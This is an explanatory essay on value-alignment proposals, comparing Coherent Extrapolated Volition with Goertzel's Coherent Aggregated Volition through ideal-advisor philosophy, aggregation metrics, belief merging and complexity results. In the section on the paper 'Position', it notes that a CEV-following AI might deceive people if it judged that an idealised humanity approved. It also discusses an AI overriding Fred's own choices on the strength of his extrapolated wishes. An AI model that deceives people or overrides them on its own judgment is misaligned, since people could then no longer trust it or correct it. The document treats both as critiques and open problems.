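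Norlin thought Rosati had shown that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also pointed out that her arguments apply only if the advisor must know everything, and not if the advisor knows as much as the person is capable of knowing. In a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati differently. He counts a person's ideals about what kind of person to be among their present motivations, so a tactless person who wishes they were kinder already has a reason to listen to the advisor. Like Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were, this does not help with someone who is content to be tactless.

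Shemmer adds a problem that more knowledge would not solve. Suppose your informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, and now wants you to convert too. You could reasonably decline. Your informed self needs some standard for deciding which of its new desires to recommend to you. One could require it to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for you, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

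### Does the case against advisors apply to CEV?

Muehlhauser and a pseudonymous co-author, crazy88, took up this question in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, posted to the forum LessWrong in 2012. An AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes may first have to extrapolate each individual's, at least in part, and this looks a lot like consulting an ideal advisor. They defend CEV by arguing that it only has to help an AI estimate what is good for people, and that an estimate can be somewhat wrong and still lead to a Nice Place to Live. An Ideal Advisor theory, by contrast, has to give a plausible answer in every case because it defines what is good for a person.

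They tested this on a "parliament", an idea they took from Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade with one another. This gives the advisors a way to settle disagreements, and it removes the need for amnesia because no one has to live several lives. But the members might still look down on the ordinary person's life or misjudge lives that none of them had lived. And if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, choosing members at random could produce a parliament whose members are mostly insane.

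Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* with an analogy to chess. He argued that telling a chess program to make wise moves is useless, but that it helps to define a good move as one that leads to a position a computable test recognises as a win, because programmers can approximate this even though no machine can calculate perfect play. He wanted a similar definition for helping people. The AI would build a model that predicts a person's decisions, separate the person's basic values from their beliefs, replace the beliefs with its own better ones, and run the model again, and the modelled person would then turn down the bleach.

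He went on to answer Sobel. Conflicting advisors had been on his list of problems from the start, which is why he had the AI calculate spread in the 2004 essay. He thought the only limit on the number of voices was how many the hardware could model, and that a model wouldn't need amnesia to survey possible lives. He suspected that Sobel's argument about advisors who recommend death relied on a quirk of human psychology. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so a fall from perfection looks terrible. These relative judgments are inconsistent, and the AI would have to replace them with judgments about outcomes anyway.

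Yudkowsky was less sure how to answer the claim that some lives can be judged only from inside. He denied that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he did not want an AI to give him some for that reason. But new parents and religious converts also say that outsiders can't understand what they have found. An AI that believes the parents and not the addict needs a standard for telling them apart. Yudkowsky admitted that he had mostly moved the difficulty into the problem of how to extrapolate.

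Describing CEV as an estimate also raises the question of what it estimates. A reader of Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's paper, quoted the philosopher David Enoch's argument that it makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be right. Arbital connects CEV with a theory of ethics in which "What is right?" means roughly "What would an idealised version of me want?" On this theory, an AI's estimate of the idealised wish can still be imperfect. But if several equally good idealised versions disagree, no further fact about what is right could decide between them.

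Gwern defends idealisation against Sobel, whom he reads as requiring a system for judging lives that never errs. He argues that no moral theory could meet this requirement. For example, a utilitarian might find a bomb that will go off if a certain computer program ever stops running, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Another reader added that a good account of value may leave some questions open, just as a good definition of baldness does not classify every head. If some of your informed selves prefer one life and some prefer another, perhaps neither life is better for you. Both replies seem right about philosophical theories, but how much they help an AI depends on how many important questions are left open.

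### When the order of two arguments settles the answer

A commenter called Marcello raised a more concrete version of the problem in 2008, while Yudkowsky was publishing his essays on ethics. Marcello suggested that the order in which you hear arguments, and even your mood at the time, could affect which ones you come to trust. This objection is the first in a long list of criticisms of CEV in the comments on Oleg Trott's *Alignment* (2024), a post that independently reinvented the idea for a single person.

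For example, suppose Nadia has inherited some money and has not decided whether to leave it to her children or give it to strangers in desperate need. We can score her view from −1 (everything to the children) to +1 (everything to the strangers), and she starts at 0. One argument is that need matters and distance does not. The other is that love for particular people is what makes life worth living, and that nobody should sacrifice it to a principle. Each gives her a reason to distrust the other, because favouring her children looks like bias after the argument from need, and impartiality looks cold after the argument from love. Suppose, then, that an argument moves her 0.6 towards its side if she is neutral or already leans that way, but only 0.2 if she leans the other way.

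Need first: 0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4

Love first: 0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4

She hears the same two arguments either way but ends up on opposite sides. Further thought widens the gap, because hearing both arguments again, in either order, takes her to +0.8 or −0.8. The effect disappears only if her leaning does not affect how much she trusts an argument, since the two arguments then cancel out.

An AI could run both orders and report that Nadia's wish has a lot of spread. It could also take the average, which is 0, but neither of her later selves would accept an even split. Asking her which order she trusts would not help much, because she has no view now and each later self would probably approve of the order that produced it.

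These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strong such effects would be in minds that think much longer and better than ours. One participant in the discussion of *Alignment* guessed that extrapolation would be fairly stable for someone twice as smart who thought for ten times as long with ten times the information, but that it might have no single limit as these resources grew. The participant compared this to a valley that looks smooth from far away but has many small hollows at the bottom, and would stop the extrapolation while it still gave sensible results. That seems a reasonable precaution, although two arguments were enough to lead Nadia to different conclusions.

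In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explored the deeper difficulty by imagining a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons he can't understand, and says that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether it is right about what he should value or has become an alien. He also imagined a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it would be learning or brainwashing.

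Carlsmith doubted that there is one correct way to idealise a person. Even someone who knows all the facts still has to decide how to weigh conflicting values. We could use whatever procedure the person favours now, but they may be torn between procedures, or favour one that would keep them ignorant. Asking which procedure they would favour once idealised is circular, and brainwashing can also produce people who approve of having been brainwashed. Idealisation also has no natural stopping point. If we trust what ten copies of someone would conclude after a thousand years, it is unclear why we shouldn't prefer what a hundred copies would conclude after a billion.

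Carlsmith still thought reflection could show him that some choices would be mistakes, since few of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. But he saw those selves as possible advisors, and thought it was up to him how far to follow them. This is awkward for CEV, because most people would not get to make that choice before the AI acted. The CEV essay's clause about extrapolating "as we wish that extrapolated" is meant to leave that choice to them, but it assumes that they have a settled wish about how to be extrapolated.

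Recent formal work helps show how definite a person's extrapolated wishes would need to be for an AI to act on them. *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026) treats a person as a series of selves, each of which chooses the next one's worldview. A self can always delay a change by keeping its present worldview for one more period. Let A be the value it places on the path ahead, h the value it places on the first period if it delays, and δ the weight on what comes after. Delaying is then worth (1 − δ)h + δA. In equilibrium no self gains by delaying, so A ≥ (1 − δ)h + δA, which simplifies to A ≥ h. The paper shows that the utility a person experiences can settle down even if their successive worldviews never become the same. If they cycle through worldviews but always act the same way, that action scores the same under every worldview in the cycle.

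Such a person would never reach a final worldview, but an AI might still know what to do for them. However, the people in this model choose worldviews for the results they bring, whereas CEV is based on what people would come to believe after hearing better arguments.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging what happens to a person by whether they would endorse it at the end. It measures how dissatisfied their final self would be with everything that happened, and sets a limit on that dissatisfaction. An AI that satisfied someone's impulses but left them full of regret would fail this test. The test would not help with Nadia, because both of her final selves would be satisfied with the path that led to them.

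### Reasons to expect disagreement

Even if each person's wish were definite, people might not agree. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considered how much human values would differ after extensive reflection. People share bodies, genes, ways of thinking and much of their upbringing, but he thought nobody had shown that this would keep their values similar once they had the power to pursue them to extremes. Pleasure, friendship and achievement usually go together in ordinary life, so two people can agree about almost everything without knowing which of these each values most. Their disagreement might emerge only when a superintelligence let them decide what to fill a galaxy with, and one chose bliss while the other chose great art. Carlsmith found it plausible that most people would be like paperclip maximisers from one another's point of view.

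Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) are also pessimistic. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research group Forethought, they ask whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They argue that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view might be too alien to motivate people, and that if there are none, people who start from different places are unlikely to end up with the same highly specific values. They think it more likely that some people will come to agree and then trade with the rest, although threats and extortion could undo the gains. MacAskill writes in his summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, that a near-best future is very unlikely by default.

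They set a higher bar than CEV does, because CEV would act on what everyone agreed on even if it fell short of the best possible future. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the essay assumes people would reach correct moral views, if there are any, by reflecting. CEV's supporters also rely heavily on reflection, but they need it only to bring out what people would want, unless they also claim that the result is morally correct.

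Others doubt that there is a common volition to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls CEV perhaps the most perfect expression of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI should help it discover. The paper maintains that people instead have the detailed, particular morality of their own culture. It singles out Yudkowsky's story about the al-Qaeda programmers as one in which the fundamentalists and the atheist turn out to share a single extrapolated volition, but in the 2004 essay they agree only to use the same procedure, and each may expect a different result. *Positive Alignment* also does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint, and aims to help many people and groups pursue different goals.

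### Reasons to expect some agreement

Many disagreements come partly from ignorance. If two people argue about which medicine to give a child, but both want the child to recover, better information could end the argument. Disputes about abortion or taxation also involve facts, but it is much less clear that facts would settle them, because people who agree about every consequence can still weigh them differently.

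Even when reflection doesn't bring people's values together, it could make their conflicts easier to resolve. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves, under broad conditions, that when agents refine their understanding of their options and of what they care about, a zero-sum conflict, in which one side gains only what the other loses, can become one where both can gain. For example, two sisters who both want their mother's house may discover that one wants to live there and the other wants the garden to stay as it is. The paper also proves that refinement can raise each side's expected payoff from bargaining. The theorems assume that thinking takes almost no time or effort, which is more realistic for people simulated by an AI than for real people. The sisters still want different things, though, so an AI could act on their compromise only if its rules counted a compromise as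 coherence.

*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, looks for agreement about means. Accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any goal, so people with very different goals have reason to want them. The paper describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because the test of a correct answer is still what humanity would want. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity approved of a kindly deception. *Position* would instead make honesty a fixed limit. This removes some of the uncertainty, but someone has to decide in advance that honesty matters more than what idealised people would want, and the AI still has no guidance about which ends to pursue.

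Arbital makes an argument like Bostrom's, that rivals could accept CEV before they know its result, and adds an example from physics. Millikan thinks that an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is a million times smaller, but they could agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence. The example works because the electron has a mass that both of them can be right or wrong about. Arbital concedes that different people probably have different moral questions in mind, so two people may expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. They might still accept CEV as an obvious and fair compromise, but that is not a reason to think their extrapolated wishes will match.

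### What should the AI do with inconsistent wishes?

In Yudkowsky's later reply, the AI would act only where people's wishes cohere, so people need not agree on everything. If their wishes don't cohere anywhere, according to Arbital, the programmers have probably chosen a "silly" definition of extrapolated volition and should rethink it. If, under some definition, there were no coherent sense in which most people would want not to be eaten by a paperclip maximiser, Yudkowsky would be so surprised that he would doubt the definition before he doubted the people.

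He defends this by asking what it means to help. If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, you should look for one they both like that isn't poisonous. If there is none, he suggests picking one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and perhaps flipping a coin to decide who gets their way. He finds it implausible that there could be no way to help a large group, since you could at least give the starving ones some pizza. If every reasonable definition of extrapolated volition failed to cohere, we might need an entirely different idea of helping, but it still should not involve giving people juice they don't know is poisoned.

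His example of an inconsistent individual also involves pizza. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because each topping would have to score higher than itself. The preferences could also cost them money, because if they have a pineapple slice, they will pay a cent to swap it for onion, another to swap the onion for mushroom, and a third to get the pineapple back. Yudkowsky notes that behavioural economists have found circular preferences like this in experiments. They can arise when each pair of options draws attention to a different quality.

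He suggests several ways to help this person. You could offer all three toppings at once and see which they pick, find out which they would enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. With enough brainpower, you could work out what they would ask you to do if they understood that their preferences were circular. If the answer depended too much on how you explained this, you could go back to one of the simpler methods. It would be less helpful to refuse to deal with them until they became consistent, to give them your own favourite topping, or to give pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best to them.

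This shows that people can help someone whose preferences are not fully consistent. The person's preferences are circular only among the three toppings, and they still definitely prefer pizza without poison. But the methods for choosing a topping could give different answers. The person might pick pineapple from the three and enjoy mushroom most. This hardly matters with pizza, because bringing either would be kind. If the preferences were about what kinds of minds to create, or about who should govern, choosing a method might amount to choosing the outcome. The example is therefore a good answer to the claim that one inconsistency makes CEV impossible, but it does not show how an AI should handle inconsistencies in the wishes that matter most.

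### Can the claim of coherence fail?

If every failure shows that someone chose the wrong definition, it may seem that no result could count against CEV. This complaint has some merit, because no single failed definition can refute the claim that some definition of extrapolation would make people's wishes cohere, and nobody can try them all.

Yudkowsky limits how often the programmers may use this excuse. He warns that a project should not take a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the attempt that passed would probably be the first whose flaws were hidden. If a faulty definition has a 10% chance of looking acceptable, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve faulty definitions gets through is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. With the roughly three tries the 2004 essay allowed, it is still about 27%. If the programmers keep trying definitions until one produces agreement,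 that agreement is weak evidence about people. They could make it stronger by deciding beforehand which definitions to try and what result would make them give up.

Whether the claim can be tested also depends on how much coherence it predicts. The claim that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction is modest, and a well-defined extrapolation could show it to be false, though Yudkowsky would want to check the definition first. The claim that people would agree enough to guide the long-term future is much more ambitious, and agreement about extinction does little to support it. In the discussion of *Alignment*, one defender of CEV told a critic that the process must produce something at least as coherent as the critic already was, since the critic had goals and wanted to keep the money in their bank account. The critic agreed that it would produce some wishes, but expected them to be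 almost arbitrary and only slightly coherent. The defender treated coherence as a matter of degree and acknowledged that nobody had fully formalised it. Without a measure of coherence and some idea of how much would be enough, the two could disagree about whether the same result meant CEV had worked.

Another participant replied that CEV does not need to find a single best answer. There may be many worlds that people would love compared with the present one, and picking one of them at random would be a very good outcome. I find this the most convincing defence against the worry about order, because Nadia's two later selves might both prefer a rich and peaceful world to ours, whoever got the inheritance. But it works only if most of the worlds people would reach by reflection are good by most other people's standards, which Carlsmith doubts.

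### Is leaving matters alone neutral?

Not intervening when wishes do not cohere works well for pizza toppings, because everyone can have their own, but less well when people want incompatible things from the same world. A reader of Arbital imagined becoming dictator of the world and trying not to be a jerk about it. The dictator could divide all resources equally or do nothing, and people could justifiably object to either. The reader accepted that growing wealth might satisfy everyone who just wants a happy, normal life. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for the same resources.

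Suppose half of humanity's extrapolated wishes are for people to settle distant galaxies, and the other half are for the galaxies to be left untouched. These wishes do not cohere, so the AI does nothing. The settlers then launch their ships, and the people who wanted untouched galaxies have lost for good. If the AI instead stops the ships to keep the options open, the settlers lose for as long as it does so. The 2004 rule that preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about does not resolve this, since strong opposition counts against coherence on both sides. Whatever the AI does, one side gets its way because of how things stood when the AI was switched on.

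Yudkowsky's juice example is closer to this case than his toppings example, because there is only one thing to share and someone may have to go without. There he suggests a compromise or a coin toss, rather than telling the helper to leave matters alone. Arbital does not explain how an AI should tell which kind of case it faces. In large conflicts over land, resources or the creation of new minds, that decision could matter as much as anything the extrapolation found.

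## How does coherent aggregated volition work, and could it be computed?

Coherent aggregated volition (CAV) avoids many of these difficulties by not extrapolating anyone's volition. It looks for a compact, consistent set of goals and beliefs close to those people hold now. Goertzel's blog post *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) presents CAV as keeping much of the spirit of CEV while being clearer and more feasible to build, though a full version would still be very difficult. Goertzel also thought the AI tools of the time were enough to prototype a simplified version right away.

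### Fred and Susie

Goertzel starts from Yudkowsky's story about Fred, in which an AI concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He says he would be extremely wary of any being that extrapolated his wishes and then imposed the result on him on the grounds that it was what he really wanted. Readers are probably glad to see a wish to commit murder overruled, so he retells the story with a marriage instead of a murder.

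Fred now wants to marry Susie, and says it is because she is smart and sexy. The AI looks inside his mind and finds that he believes sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and that he hopes one day to become a being of pure energy who feels no lust. It also finds that he is unconsciously attracted to Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and that his stated reasons are rationalisations. When the AI reduces this attraction in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred rejects the marriage and is disgusted with his earlier self. By the reasoning of the original story, marrying Susie is not part of Fred's volition.

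The two stories have the same structure, so anyone who accepts the conclusion about Steve but not the one about Susie has to explain the difference. One difference is that a murder has a victim, but Yudkowsky deliberately set that aside when he told the story. His rules on coherence provide a better answer. Few people would have any settled wish about whom Fred marries, so an AI that acts only on widely shared wishes would probably leave the couple alone. This protects Fred only if the initial dynamic includes those rules, and it does not make the extrapolated wish any more recognisably his.

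Goertzel was also unsure which future Fred the AI should listen to. If Fred is inconsistent, he could develop in many directions, depending on what happens to him and on processes in his own mind that may be chaotic. The AI could take an average of the future Freds, but different kinds of average may give different answers. The present Fred might not accept any of them as himself. Goertzel therefore uses "volition" in roughly its ordinary sense, for what a person chooses, and concludes that Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

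This makes volition much easier to identify, but it means CAV has to count Fred's wish to kill Steve. His wish does no harm as long as nearly everybody else wants Steve to live. A larger group with murderous wishes would be more of a problem.

### Mijic's list

Goertzel built on Roko Mijic's list of five desirable properties for a superintelligence. Mijic had treated CEV as one of many possible designs that would have them. The AI should get most of its goals from human minds while it is running, rather than from its programmers beforehand. It should correct preferences that depend on factual mistakes, reflect on preferences and revise them, and combine the preferences of a whole group. Finally, it should be a "singleton", the only superintelligence, with control over everything it can reach.

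Goertzel agreed with the idea of taking goals from human minds, reflecting on them and combining them. He thought no one could yet know whether a singleton would be best. CAV does not depend on the answer, because it could supply goals for a singleton, for one AI among many equals, or for a group of AIs that each used different settings.

He had more doubts about correcting mistakes. If someone has adapted their whole life to a false belief, it is hard to predict what they would want once they knew the truth, partly because this would depend on how the people around them reacted. He thought an AI should lean towards correct beliefs, but that these should not always override a person's preferences and attitudes.

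CAV mostly leaves out reflection. Goertzel suggested measuring people's goals and beliefs only when they are in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude people in a rage or a manic episode, or teaching people to be more reflective beforehand. He acknowledged that the first option would fall far short of the deep reflection in CEV. Neither option would do much about cruel opinions that people hold calmly and have thought about.

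### The search for a shared gobs

Goertzel calls a goal and belief set a "gobs". He combines goals and beliefs because people define their goals in terms of their beliefs. For example, an AI could not understand someone's wish to keep evil spirits out of the house without knowing what they believe about spirits. A gobs may contain contradictions, and a person may hold several gobses to different degrees.

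A "gobs metric" measures the distance between two gobses. People may disagree about these distances too, since one person may see two religions as nearly the same while another sees them as opposites. Goertzel expected people's metrics to differ less than their gobses.

CAV takes the gobses of a whole population and searches for a single gobs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the population's gobses, and the amount of evidence for its beliefs. If we give each criterion a weight, we can write the score of a candidate gobs G as

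score(G) = a × consistency(G) + b × compactness(G) + c × similarity(G) + d × evidence(G).

Goertzel also mentions looking for a Pareto optimum instead of using weights. A Pareto optimum here is a gobs that nobody could improve on one criterion without making it worse on another. There may be a great many of these, and someone would still have to choose one.

The criteria often conflict. Many people think that lying is wrong except in many situations that they would struggle to list. "Never lie" is more compact but further from what they believe. Yudkowsky's main argument against giving an AI a list of values was that any list would leave things out, and rewarding compactness encourages leaving out whatever is small or complicated. The similarity criterion counteracts this, so how much of human morality survives depends on the sizes of b and c.

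Commenting on the post, Ed Porter pointed out that Goertzel had not discussed how important different goals are to people. He thought that a minority's strong wish should sometimes outweigh an opposing wish that matters less to the majority. CEV has a rule for this. Goertzel replied that such details were important and belonged in a longer account of CAV, since the post was only a sketch.

Goertzel also considered letting the population help choose the metric. The AI would look for a metric that is compact and similar on average to the metrics people use. This requires a measure of similarity between metrics, which Goertzel says one must simply assume, and he thought going any further would be overkill. The programmers therefore have to make the final choice, however many of the others they leave to the population.

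### How much depends on the settings

Goertzel lists six "free parameters" that whoever builds the system must choose: how to take the average, what model of computation to use for measuring compactness, which logic to use for checking consistency, how to measure evidence, how to combine the four criteria, and which search algorithm to use.

A small example shows how much the choice of average can matter. Suppose five people answer three independent questions about whether a superintelligence should cure ageing, settle Mars and create new kinds of minds. Three answer no to everything and two answer yes to everything. Assume every possible set of answers is equally consistent, compact and well supported, so that only similarity matters. The distance between two sets is the number of questions on which they differ.

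If the shared set contains one yes, its distance is 1 from each of the three people and 2 from each of the other two. The distances add up to 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and their squares add up to 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11. The totals for all the possibilities are as follows.

| Number of yes answers | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |

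If the AI minimises the sum of the distances, it chooses no to everything, and the majority gets all it wants. If it minimises the sum of the squared distances, large distances count for more, and it chooses a set with one yes. It might cure ageing but leave Mars alone and create no new minds. None of the five people holds this view. Three sets tie at 11, so the calculation doesn't determine which question should get the yes.

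Goertzel suggests raising each distance to a power p before taking the average. The plain sum has p = 1 and the sum of squares has p = 2. In this example the result changes at about p = 1.22, so the majority gets everything at p = 1.2 but has to give something up at p = 1.3. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer one of these values that isn't really a reason to prefer its result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* has a more familiar example. Two friends want to buy an acquaintance a book for her birthday and take her out to dinner, and a third friend wants to do neither. A rule that minimises total dissatisfaction would have them do both. A rule that spreads dissatisfaction evenly would have them do one or the other, so that each friend is disappointed about one thing. Both rules are reasonable, and mathematics can't tell the friends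 which kind of fairness they want. (Goertzel renamed his idea coherent blended volition in 2012 because, as LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* explains, people were confusing aggregation with averaging.)

Goertzel calls the free parameters "a feature not a bug". He intended CAV as an approach that thoughtful people or AGIs could use to produce a family of different goal sets, all friendly to humans, rather than as an automatic recipe for one correct set. He expected groups to argue for different parameters, but thought CAV would still be better than approaches that don't try to benefit people broadly. He also suspected that CEV would have as many free parameters if anyone described it as precisely. He found them more disturbing in CEV, because some weight in a formula might decide whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

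He was probably right about CEV. Tarleton made a similar point in his 2010 paper, describing CEV as a family of procedures with the same five properties that Mijic listed. He noted that there is no reason to expect the same result if the AI corrects factual errors, reflects and aggregates in a different order. Three steps can come in six orders, so there are at least six versions of CEV even before any numerical values are chosen.

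But free parameters cause a political problem for CAV that is less serious for CEV. Bostrom argued that rivals might accept CEV because each could hope that reflection would favour their side. CAV works from what people want today, which pollsters can already estimate. In the example, the three people who answered no would insist on p = 1, and the other two would hold out for p = 2. Both groups would have good arguments about fairness and would know what they stood to gain. A conflict over the goals of a superintelligence could therefore become a conflict over p.

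### When the majority contradicts itself

The questions in that example were independent, so no set of answers could be inconsistent. Real goals and beliefs depend on one another, so a majority vote on each question can produce a contradiction even if every voter is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a court case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. A defendant is liable if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. One judge thinks both are true, so the defendant is liable. Another thinks the contract forbade the action but the defendant did not do it, and a third thinks the defendant did it but the contract allowed it. A majority therefore agrees that the contract forbade the action and that the defendant did it, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

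We can write each judge's view as three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the judges hold 111, 100 and 010. The majority view is 110, which breaks the legal rule. Four views are consistent with the rule, and an AI can measure how far each one is from the judges' views.

| View | Distances from the three judges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 110 (inconsistent) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 111 | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
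| 100 | 2, 0, 2 | 4 |
| 010 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| 000 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |

The consistent views with the lowest total distance are the three the judges already hold, and they tie at 4, so the method only reproduces the judges' disagreement. Squaring the distances does not break the tie, since all three views then total 8.

A different distance measure does break the tie. Duddy and Piggins (2012), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that counting differences exaggerates some disagreements. The views 111 and 100 differ on two questions, but anyone who changes their mind about whether the defendant did it must also change the verdict, so there is only one disagreement. Duddy and Piggins would instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes needed to get from one view to the other. By that measure, 111 is 1 away from each of the other two judges' views, which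 are 2 away from each other. The totals are then 2 for 111, 3 for each of the other judges' views and 4 for 000, so the defendant is liable. The same three views can therefore give a different result depending on the metric.

CAV can also select an inconsistent view, which most judges would find very strange. Consistency is only one of its four criteria, so the AI can trade it for similarity. The inconsistent majority view has a total distance of 3 from the judges, less than any consistent view. It is therefore a Pareto optimum, and it gets the best score if the penalty for inconsistency is worth less than one unit of distance. To rule this out, one would have to make consistency an absolute requirement or give it enough weight that it always outweighs the other criteria.

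### Repairing beliefs one at a time

Goertzel had a practical reason for searching for the whole gobs at once. In experiments with PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks), a system that reasons with uncertain beliefs, he gave it an inconsistent set of beliefs and had it replace them one at a time with beliefs that fitted better with the rest. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even though a consistent set existed fairly close to it.

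For example, suppose you believe that Ann is in Paris and that Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve are in Rome. You are also very sure that Ann and Bob are travelling together, slightly less sure about Bob and Carol, less sure again about Carol and Dan, and least sure about Dan and Eve. The simplest repair is to decide that Ann is in Rome. But if you decide instead that Bob is in Paris, you replace the contradiction about Ann and Bob with a slightly milder one about Bob and Carol. You can then decide that Carol, Dan and Eve are in Paris too, one at a time. Each step makes your beliefs more consistent, but you end up changing your mind about four people when changing it about one would have been enough.

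Goertzel concluded that repeated refinement is not always a good way to turn inconsistent beliefs into consistent ones close to the originals. He conceded that this is not exactly what CEV does, and the post gives no figures or details of the experiments. The lesson also matters less for CEV because CEV does not aim to stay close to the original beliefs. But the experiments suggest that a long series of small changes, each of which looks like an improvement, can move beliefs far from where they started for no good reason. An AI following CEV would need some way to distinguish such drift from moral growth.

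### Growing up without help

Goertzel also had an "uneasy feeling" that CEV would bypass something essential about being human. He thought that growing past their illusions and contradictions over time is part of who people are. If Fred realises by himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way, that is part of being Fred. A super-AI would take this away if it worked it out for him and arranged his world accordingly. Goertzel wondered whether a mind with all its contradictions resolved, including the unconscious ones, would still be human in any sense we would recognise.

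CAV would summarise humanity as it is and change along with it. Goertzel admitted that CAV would probably keep more of humanity's "bad" aspects than CEV would, and said that it just felt "more human". CAV may appeal less to people who suffer from those aspects.

CAV is supposed to change along with humanity, but how it would do so also needs more detail. Its definition describes how to make one summary, but not when to make the next or how the AI should behave in between. By the time of the second summary, the AI would have been acting on the first for years, and people might have adopted some of the AI's goals because they had grown up with it. A match between the two summaries would then be weak evidence that the AI had understood people. Goertzel's earlier scheme for repeated extrapolation has the same problem.

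### Could someone have built a prototype?

Goertzel proposed starting with simple artificial agents. These could be agents controlled by OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, or even simpler ones whose goals and beliefs are written in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements using words like "and", "or" and "not". He thought this would teach researchers something about CAV, though the results might not carry over to humans or to highly intelligent AGIs.

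Nobody seems to have published such a prototype. The LessWrong summary of CAV mentions prototyping it in the foreseeable future but names no implementation. A small experiment could easily have gone unnoticed, but Goertzel's later writing or the summary would probably mention a successful one.

Research on belief merging offers a better way to judge whether CAV was practical. Belief merging means combining several conflicting sources of information into one consistent set, a very similar problem that computer scientists have studied since the 1990s. Goertzel's post does not mention this work, and the researchers were not writing about CAV, so the conclusions below about CAV are this report's own.

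The closest relative of CAV is probably the framework in *DA2 merging operators* (Konieczny, Lang and Marquis 2004), published six years before Goertzel's post. It measures how far each possible state of the world is from each statement a person accepts, combines these distances into a score for that person, and then combines everyone's scores. The merged result is the set of states with the best overall score among those that satisfy some fixed constraints. Like CAV, the framework lets users choose the distance measure and the methods of averaging, and it can handle people whose statements contradict each other. The statements can be goals instead of beliefs. Unlike CAV, it has no criteria for compactness or evidence, and the merged result must always be consistent.

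The framework shows how much the result can depend on Goertzel's free parameters. *DA2 merging operators* works through an example in which four sources disagree about two statements, a and b, and one source also has an opinion about a third. Depending on the settings, the merged result is that a and b are both true, that both are false, or that a is true and b is false. One combination of settings yields no information at all. The paper presents this as flexibility, much as Goertzel does. It also warns that counting differences gives results that depend heavily on which statements are chosen as basic. If the programmers of a CAV split one religious question into ten, for example, disagreement about religion could count ten times as much.

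### How hard is the calculation?

With n yes/no statements, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. That is about a million for 20 statements and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, which is too many for any computer to check. A better method is to ask whether any consistent set has a total distance from the population of at most some number k. Suppose 1,000 people have answered 100 questions. The total distance can't be more than 100,000, so the AI can first try k = 50,000, then 25,000 or 75,000 depending on the answer, and so on. After at most 17 questions it knows the smallest possible total. It can then find out with one more question whether a particular belief belongs to every consistent set with that total.

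Each of these questions can be very hard, however. Nobody knows a method that always quickly finds a set that is consistent and close enough, but a proposed set is easy to check. Problems whose solutions are easy to check in this way belong to a class called NP. Another class, Θ₂ᵖ, contains the problems a computer could solve efficiently if it could get answers to a fairly small number of NP questions, where that number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that finding the closest consistent set is as hard as any problem in Θ₂ᵖ, and calls the rule "very hard to compute".

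The paper also proves that simpler rules can be computed quickly. One is to take a majority vote on every statement, although the result may be inconsistent. Another is to vote only on certain basic statements and work out the rest by logic, which in the court case would make the defendant liable. But someone has to decide which statements are basic. This is fairly clear with a contract, but it is much less clear whether people value freedom because it makes them happy, or value happiness partly because it comes from living freely.

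Other shortcuts also have drawbacks. *Exploring the rationality of some syntactic merging operators (extended version)* (2012) describes merging rules that a computer can carry out efficiently but that lack some of the logical properties researchers want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "average-voter rule", which picks the submitted set with the smallest total distance from the others. This would solve a problem in the example with five people, because the AI could never choose a view that nobody holds. For CAV, it would mean giving the AI the complete goals and beliefs of whichever person is closest overall to everyone else. That person would probably contradict themselves, as most of us do, so the AI would not have a consistent gobs.

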